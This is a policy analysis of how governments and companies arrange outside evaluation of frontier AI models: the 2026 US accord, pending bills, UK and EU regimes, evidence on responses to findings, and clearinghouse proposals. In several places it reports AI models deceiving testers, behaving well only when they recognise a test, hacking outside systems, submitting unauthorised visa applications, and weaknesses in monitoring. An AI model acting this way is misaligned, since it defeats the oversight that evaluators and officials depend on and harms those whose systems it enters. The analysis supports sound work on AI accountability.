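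Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. They did so but kept it confidential. On September 9, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged the president to publish it. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell what a participating company has agreed to or what the government does if a test goes badly.

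The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, warns that the process could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would attract attackers.

The process may be less voluntary than it looks. According to the same briefing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. A company that knows this could happen again has reason to cooperate early, but also to be careful about what it shows the government.

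### The testing centre and its critics

The government already had a civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Congressional Research Service points out that NIST's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency or cover every frontier developer.

Whitford (2026), in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US*, reported in July that technology companies and policy groups were both worried about the government's lack of openness, and that civilian and intelligence agencies appeared to coordinate poorly. The complaint about openness is more persuasive because it comes both from companies, which want to know what standard their models must meet, and from policy groups, which want to know whether anyone is applying a standard.

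Under the order, the lead agencies consult several bodies, including NIST, and the NSA's director makes the final decision on which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It adds that the government has set no criteria for trusted partners. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on what a partner does, and federally funded research centres to make independent assessments.

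There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Published questions could end up in a model's training data, and a published threshold would show foreign developers what the NSA considers dangerous. But these reasons don't justify hiding the criteria for partners, the number of models the government has tested or the average length of a review. The government could publish these quarterly without revealing any test question.

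A non-profit evaluator has no defined role in this process. Agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". An evaluator could perhaps qualify as a trusted partner, but without criteria it cannot know how to apply.

### The accord of September 29

Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

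Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
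- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed the dates set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is weaker, as each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by January 31, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The December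 statement lists Musk's company as SpaceX.

A company must hire an auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards for the auditor to check, and it writes those standards itself. An auditor hired in December could help by commenting on the draft standards, but would then be assessing rules it had helped to write. Desai warns about a similar conflict when a firm reviews controls it helped to design. The company could avoid this conflict by publishing its draft and letting several outsiders comment.

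The accord sets no penalty for missing a date and no deadline for the auditor to finish. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Breaking a public promise can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. But it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise this vague.

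Desai mainly criticises the accord for not defining who may conduct an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One signatory could give a team nearly the same access as an employee, another could pay a consultancy to check a few documents, and both would have met the commitment. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the accord gives officials no clear right to see them. Officials will have to ask the company for the findings unless the auditor has negotiated the right to publish.

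The administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, may be a better channel. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that it adopted its charter on October 15 and had 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, which gives it until February 12, 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of and accountability for models.

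*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned companies against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

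The planned system is for reports from companies. If Michael also opened it to outside evaluators, they would have a named recipient for urgent findings, and the government could compare a company's report with what its evaluator saw. Evaluators would need contracts that allow such reports.

### Bills that would give evaluators a legal role

Several federal proposals would go further than the accord, but no federal law yet requires outside evaluation of frontier models.

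| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | License outside organisations to judge developers' safety frameworks | Bipartisan proposal in Congress; not law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Give a role to evaluators, who would need no licence | Leaked draft that Anthropic has said it will revise |
| Great American AI Act | Set out frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing | Published as a discussion draft in June; not law |
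| AI Civil Rights Act | Require evaluation of certain models before deployment | Proposed in the House; not law |

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed Independent Verification Organizations would evaluate whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield expect this to create a market that attracts engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, who currently have no trusted outside assessment to base prices on. The organisations would judge results as well as paperwork, which is much harder than checking that a company followed its own policy.

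On October 16, 2026, Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

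The two proposals differ most on who may act as an evaluator. Licensing would let a public body keep out incompetent or compromised evaluators and revoke licences after bad work. Without licensing, new groups could enter quickly, and a hostile administration could not silence a critic by refusing a licence. But a company could then choose the least demanding evaluator, much as plants in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors.

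The court test in Anthropic's draft matters at least as much, because the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophe to delay a release. METR's recent reviews found that risk was low but that Anthropic's evidence for this was inadequate. A finding like that, the most common kind evaluators make, would fall far short of the test, so it would have no legal effect even though the draft gives evaluators a legal role.

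States have moved faster, though mainly towards disclosure. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which California passed the following year and which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that New York has also passed frontier AI legislation and that the bipartisan federal draft published in June would temporarily override certain state laws. If Congress overrides state disclosure rules before it creates a federal duty, evaluators could have less legal support than they do now.

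### Britain and the European Union

The British government tests models itself, through the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's staff work for the state, so ministers can hear a result the same day and ask what it means. The institute has described its tests as a second check on the companies' own work, and it does not certify models as safe. It cannot stop a release, so its influence comes from the quality of its tests and from companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

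This arrangement gives non-profits a smaller role, since ministers already have technical advice. But a government institute can hardly criticise its own government's dealings with a company. Byrne's committee was pursuing findings from METR, and Parliament benefits from a source of evidence that ministers don't control.

The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories send the European AI Office a report on each model, attach any available reports from outside evaluators, and explain why if they used none. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the act's duties still apply to it.

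The code calls for "appropriate" outside access, and developers can make a first guess at what that means. A company might decide that two weeks of access through a public interface is appropriate for a model that writes most of its own code. An evaluator that disagrees should say in its report what access it lacked and which question it could not answer as a result. The AI Office can then ask the company why, and a few such cases would make the meaning of "appropriate" clearer.

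Unlike the UK institute, the European Commission has legal powers over developers. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a formal alert about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU. An evaluator that cannot get a company to respond could take its evidence to that panel, a channel with no close equivalent in the US or UK.

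### Who should do the checking

The best argument for letting the industry police itself is speed. Companies understand their own systems, can change a control within days, and don't have to wait for a legislature to define a new danger. The accord took effect without a vote, and its signatories agreed to keep meeting to update their standards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred working with the companies to regulating them. There is also some evidence of candour. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its records and disclosed incidents of its own.

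Freedman and Hadfield draw the opposite lesson from the same incidents. Anthropic did not detect its models' intrusions when they happened, and the public learned of them only because the company chose to disclose them. Internal warnings do not always work either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems. Amodei himself called the accord only "a start". Self-policing works best for problems that a company wants to fix and can fix cheaply, but officials most need outside help when a fix would delay a release.

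Government testing makes most sense when assessing a danger requires classified information. Only a government can test a model against classified knowledge of its country's weaknesses or its enemies' methods. Its testers don't depend on fees from companies, and they can pass a result directly to someone with authority to act. These advantages are greatest for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and much smaller for questions about how a company makes decisions. A test that only the government can see also gives the public little reason for confidence. If one agency writes the test, runs it and keeps the result, its mistakes may go unnoticed for years.

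A legal duty to accept outside review would cover companies that refuse all voluntary reviews, which may be the ones that most need them. It would also protect evaluators from losing access after an unwelcome report. Freedman and Hadfield compare AI developers with Boeing and drug companies, which don't make the final decision on whether their own products are safe enough.

That comparison is fair about incentives but less so about the science. Aviation inspectors have established tests for a cracked wing, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement on which risks matter most. If a law named particular tests, weak ones could become a formality that companies pass while risks emerge that the tests don't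 cover. Desai adds that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers.

Legislators can avoid much of this by requiring access by law without prescribing the tests. A statute could specify who must admit evaluators, which records they may see, and which agency receives the findings, while evaluators and government scientists keep revising the methods. Government testers could handle the questions that need classified information. Day-to-day oversight would still depend mostly on the companies' own controls, since no outsider can watch every training run.

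The statute would also have to provide for inconclusive findings, such as those in METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report. Under the accord, a review like that would go to a board committee, which could note it and take no further action. If the law required only a verdict on whether risks are acceptable, the evaluator might have to report an inconclusive finding as a pass. A better law would let the agency set a deadline, perhaps 60 days, for the company to supply the missing evidence, and restrict the model's riskiest uses if the company missed it.

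## Judging whether an intermediary deserves trust

It would be very rare for an agency to restrict a model because of an outside evaluator's finding. Evaluators have published findings about frontier models since 2023, and researchers have now counted how often companies and governments visibly acted on those findings.

### What companies did about the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, draws on 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own public safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers'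 preset criteria for significant risk.

The researchers then looked for a company response to each of the 179 findings. They counted only specific and proportionate mitigations that the company had publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

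The 86% includes any problem that a company fixed quietly, or announced fixing without crediting the evaluator, so the share of warnings that companies ignored may be lower. A company may keep a fix quiet because describing it could help an attacker, or leave out the credit because its own staff found the flaw first. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154, the share without a fix would fall to 43%, but outsiders cannot tell whether half is a reasonable guess. Companies also had less time to respond to findings from the last months of the sample.

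The sample also covers only published findings. A company may have fixed some flaws during testing, before anyone wrote them up, and may have used a contract to block publication of other findings. The true record could therefore be better or worse than the published one. Casper has also co-written proposals for auditing AI companies and placing evaluators inside them, so he has a professional interest in showing that the present system is too weak.

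Even with these limits, the study supports the narrower conclusion that officials usually cannot tell from public documents whether a company acted on an outside warning. The Belfer Center contrasts this with the food, drug, energy, transport and finance industries, and recommends formal mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up modelled on theirs.

Following up on recommendations doesn't always require strong legal powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, cannot order anyone to make changes. But the Department of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations to it within 90 days, and the board publishes its view of whether the response is acceptable. An AI evaluator could already start a similar public record of its recommendations and the responses, although companies would have no duty to reply.

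### Whether a finding has held up a release

Public cases in which an outside finding clearly delayed a frontier model are hard to find. Perhaps the closest came in 2025, when Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found high rates of deception and advised against deploying that version. Anthropic instead released a later version and said it had largely fixed the cause, which was that the model followed harmful instructions too readily. But Anthropic's staff had also seen similar behaviour, so the company might have made the same changes without Apollo.

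There is better evidence that outside testing has changed safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US government's testing centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI said some of these led to fixes. In both cases the testers worked for governments, and OpenAI could make the repairs without giving up a release.

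Non-profits have mostly influenced how companies test and monitor. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, along with OpenAI's follow-up. OpenAI's response is therefore documented, but a company can improve an experiment without changing the model or its release date. In March 2026, METR's work on Anthropic's monitoring systems exposed previously unknown vulnerabilities.

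Delays are a poor measure of an evaluator's value. An evaluator that examines a safe model should not delay it. A company that expects an outside test may also fix problems beforehand, and a count of its responses to findings would not include those fixes. But delays would also be absent if evaluators reported too late to affect the release, or if companies overruled them. To tell these explanations apart, officials would need to know when the company received a finding, what release date it had planned at the time, what it changed, and whether the evaluator tested the model again.

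*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes arrangements that would create much of this record. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including recommendations the company had not yet addressed. The company would make a senior employee accountable for its response, publish a plan saying which recommendations it would adopt, and report on its progress. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as the practice matured, to a government body if other mechanisms failed. The company could still reject a recommendation, but officials would know.

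### What outside review can get wrong

Companies have described their new arrangements with evaluators largely in terms of access. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, discusses how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised that access. The distinction in its title is sound, because an evaluator could spend a year in a company's office, read every file it asked for, and still have no way to tell a safe model from one that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Huo (2026) reported, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, widespread questions about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

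Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's stated safety claims, which gives their access a purpose and allows a clear negative result. Apollo concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Because the developer writes the claims, it can also pass by claiming only what it can easily prove. An evaluator therefore needs the right to test claims the developer left out, starting with the risks named in the developer's own safety policy.

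Another objection is that voluntary review can make a company more credible without placing it under oversight. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Evelyn Aswad, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. A company can tell customers and legislators about its evaluators from the day it appoints them, before they have found anything. When Anthropic announced METR's access in October, it also cited its pledge under the White House accord. The announcement was accurate, but a reader could easily mistake the promise of an evaluation for evidence of safety.

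An evaluator's hope of being invited back can also influence its current evaluation, and Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1, the evaluators' own independence standard, cannot prevent this. METR's history with Anthropic is some evidence against this fear. Five months after METR published its critical May review of the February report, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

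That episode shows that METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning and keep its access. It was a fairly mild test, though, because METR agreed that the risk was low. A review that called the risk unacceptably high just before a major release would be a much harder test, and that hasn't happened yet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (2026), by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, calls voluntary commitments a start but argues that real safety requires enforceable standards and independent oversight.

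Compulsory review can fail if the law requiring it is badly designed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poor system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found published audits from only 18.

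A frontier AI law could fail in the same way. Illinois's SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. This improves on voluntary review, which a developer can refuse. But the developer still hires the auditor and writes the safety framework that is one of the law's main requirements. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework, and the company could then use the report to argue against stricter rules.

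*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic of evaluation organisations, argues that evaluations leave outsiders to show that a model is dangerous, when its developer should have to show that it is safe. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is and how to make AI safe, and the essay argues that this uncertainty calls for caution.

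This describes much of the present system fairly well. But a law could put the burden of proof back on developers by treating an inconclusive review as a failure to prove the developer's safety claims. Someone who thinks no available evidence could justify building more powerful models would still object, and better evaluations can't settle that disagreement.

### A clearinghouse to check the checkers

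Evaluators need to be inspected too. NTIA's *Financial assurance*, part of the agency's 2024 report on AI accountability, collected suggestions that included audit oversight boards modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB after the Enron scandal to register and inspect the firms that audit public companies. Its inspectors check a selection of finished audits to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. In 2023 they found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, although they deliberately choose many of the riskier ones. So even an old profession with detailed standards makes many mistakes that its clients do not report.

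The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to stand between AI developers and their auditors and handle accreditation, audit assignments and money. The clearinghouse that the Frontier Security Institute describes would instead pool companies' findings about threats.

Auditors would have to be accredited against minimum standards before receiving work, and the clearinghouse would oversee them directly. Singapore already has a scheme of this general kind. According to its *AI Tester Accreditation* page, the AI Verify Foundation formally recognises firms that test generative AI applications, following an independent assessment, and introduces accredited firms to potential customers. The scheme shows that accreditation can work for commercial testing, but it is weaker evidence for frontier models, because checking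 a bank's chatbot requires different skills from looking for hidden abilities in an unreleased model.

The science also limits what accreditation can mean. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute, which had a different name until 2025, considered the field too young for evaluations to certify that a system is safe. A clearinghouse could reasonably certify that an auditor has competent staff, secure computers and acceptable conflict-of-interest rules, but it should not imply that a model is safe because an accredited auditor examined it. It should also repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, as the engineers did in the Gujarat trial, and suspend auditors whose work repeatedly fails the check.

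Next, a developer that needed an audit would apply to the clearinghouse, which would assign an accredited auditor so that the developer could not look for a lenient one. The clearinghouse would need a published rule for choosing among the few suitable teams. It should allow the developer to object to a team over a specific conflict of interest, but not to choose the replacement.

Payment would come from a voluntary industry fee. The main danger is that a company might leave. If six developers each paid $5 million a year, one that left after a bad report would cut the clearinghouse's income by a sixth, and that risk might make the clearinghouse cautious. The law requires public companies to fund the PCAOB, which removes that threat. A voluntary scheme could reduce it by requiring members to commit for several years, or by persuading government departments to buy AI only from members. The federation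 also wants the funding to support new auditing firms, which would make it easier to replace an auditor that has a conflict of interest.

The clearinghouse would then need rules for handling results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* suggests a usable set for a similar system:

- The company and the oversight body would both receive the full report, including confidential material.
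- If an audit covered both a model's developer and a business using the model, each would receive the findings relevant to its own system, without the other's secrets.
- Anonymous summaries would bring together lessons from many audits, such as recurring failures and trends in the auditors' own performance.
- The public would receive a statement of the overall result, what the audit covered and its limitations.

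Under these rules, a public body would have automatically received METR's full November assessment of Anthropic. The public might still see very little evidence, but someone outside Anthropic and METR could check whether the redactions hid a problem.

The proposal's greatest weakness is its dependence on the federal government. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and that these agencies should therefore oversee private auditors instead of doing all the technical work themselves. But political appointees could also pressure a federal clearinghouse. They might withdraw a critic's accreditation, or assign a friendly auditor to a favoured company. A right of appeal to a court would help protect critics, and assigning auditors at random from a published list would make favouritism easier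 to detect.

### Licensing and competition

Accreditation shows buyers that an auditor is competent, but unaccredited auditors can usually keep working. A licence is stricter, because only licensed auditors may carry out legally required audits. Airia's *Who are independent verification organizations and what do they audit*, a software vendor's account of a draft bill, describes state-licensed auditors who would examine large developers twice a year and have no direct business relationship with them. That condition would exclude Accenture from auditing Anthropic. Read literally, it would also exclude any auditor paid by the developer, so the bill would need another way to fund the audits. Airia also complains that the draft hardly explains what the auditors would do in practice.

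Licensing makes most sense once audits are compulsory, but the state would have to write good standards first. If it licensed evaluators according to today's tests, it could keep out a new group with a better method while protecting established groups whose methods had stopped working.

Supporters of competition hope that rivalry will produce better methods. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent AI assessment, describes in its *Congressional Briefing* a marketplace that would reward rigour and continuous improvement. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, co-wrote the article supporting the FRONTIER Act, so the organisation sees competition and licensing as compatible. Shared assurance levels, like those Brundage and colleagues propose, would let buyers compare rival auditors.

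Competition pushes suppliers to improve at whatever their customers choose them for. Before the financial crisis of 2008, issuers of mortgage securities could shop among credit-rating agencies, which gave the agencies a commercial reason to rate generously. AI developers could shop for evaluators in the same way. If the customer were a clearinghouse, a government or an insurer, evaluators would have more reason to compete by finding real flaws. The customer would still need to check their work, because an evaluator that raises many false alarms can look more rigorous than an accurate one.

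In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht expects opponents of AI safety policies to attack the links between evaluators and the campaigners who recommend using them. He suggests that evaluation companies become stricter for-profit technical businesses with less attachment to a mission, and that government institutes and civil society groups hire and direct them. This would answer some of the criticism of personal ties and shared donors, but it would work only if those buyers had enough money and access to the models. Without both, the evaluators would soon depend on developers for contracts.

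Different kinds of tests can be handled in different ways. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, considers evaluations developed by governments, their contractors, independent organisations and AI companies. The best choice of developer depends partly on conflicts of interest and on who has the necessary information and skills. For instance, a company's engineers may be best placed to design a test of an unusual internal tool, but an outsider should decide whether the company has passed.

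Of the three approaches, the clearinghouse deals most directly with the problem of companies choosing their own examiners. Accredited groups could still compete on quality within it, and a licence could be added when the law requires an audit. None of this is ready for use, so officials have to judge today's intermediaries one at a time.

### Six questions for an official

Officials can learn a good deal by asking who pays, who can end the access, who controls publication, what the evaluator saw, who heard the findings, and what changed. The table applies these six questions to two arrangements at Anthropic and to the UK AI Security Institute.

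| Question | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Donors; Anthropic supplies free tokens | Anthropic pays for the evaluation; Accenture also sells services built on Claude | The British government |
| Who can end the access? | Anthropic, within the terms of a contract | Anthropic, which is also a business partner | Any participating company, because testing is voluntary |
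| Who controls publication? | METR, but Anthropic can require redactions | Anthropic can block or redact, depending on the tier it has given Accenture | The institute, within government secrecy rules and its agreements with companies |
| What did the evaluator see? | Interviews, internal data and scores for unreleased models; little about their architecture | Planned work covers models' behaviour, alignment and safeguards | Models before release |
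| Who heard the findings? | Anthropic; the public, in redacted form | Anthropic; others only if the terms allow it | Ministers and the developer; the public in some cases | 
| What changed? | METR exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring; no documented delay to a release | Too early to judge | OpenAI strengthened some safeguards after the institute's reports |

The answers in the table show that METR faces more pressure over access than over money. Anthropic could do METR little financial harm beyond withdrawing the tokens, but by denying access it could end the work that makes METR influential. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, although the redactions can keep readers from checking them. Officials can reasonably trust METR to report what it believes, but the answers do not settle whether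 METR is right.

Accenture's answers show a serious conflict of interest, but they don't show that its work is poor. Officials should give extra weight to any severe criticism of Claude that Accenture publishes, because publishing it would go against Accenture's commercial interest. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Officials should therefore ask Accenture for its actual terms before relying on its findings.

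The UK institute depends on the government rather than on a developer's money. The table leaves out what ministers did after hearing a finding. The government can ignore an institute that does its job well, so Parliament should ask ministers as well as companies what changed after a finding.

All three evaluators could answer every question well and still be wrong about a model that recognised their tests, so officials should also look at each evaluator's past performance. They could keep a dated list of its main judgements and compare them with later incidents and the results of repeated tests. The list would take years to become informative, and officials would learn little from it about catastrophes that have never happened, but it would show if an evaluator often gave reassurance shortly before something went wrong.

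The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in from public sources, for the reasons shown in the Belfer Center's count. Officials can get more of this information without a new law. When an evaluator publishes a serious finding, a minister or committee can write to the company to ask what it has changed, give it 90 days to reply, and then ask the evaluator whether the change works. If the company refuses to answer, the minister or committee can publish the refusal.
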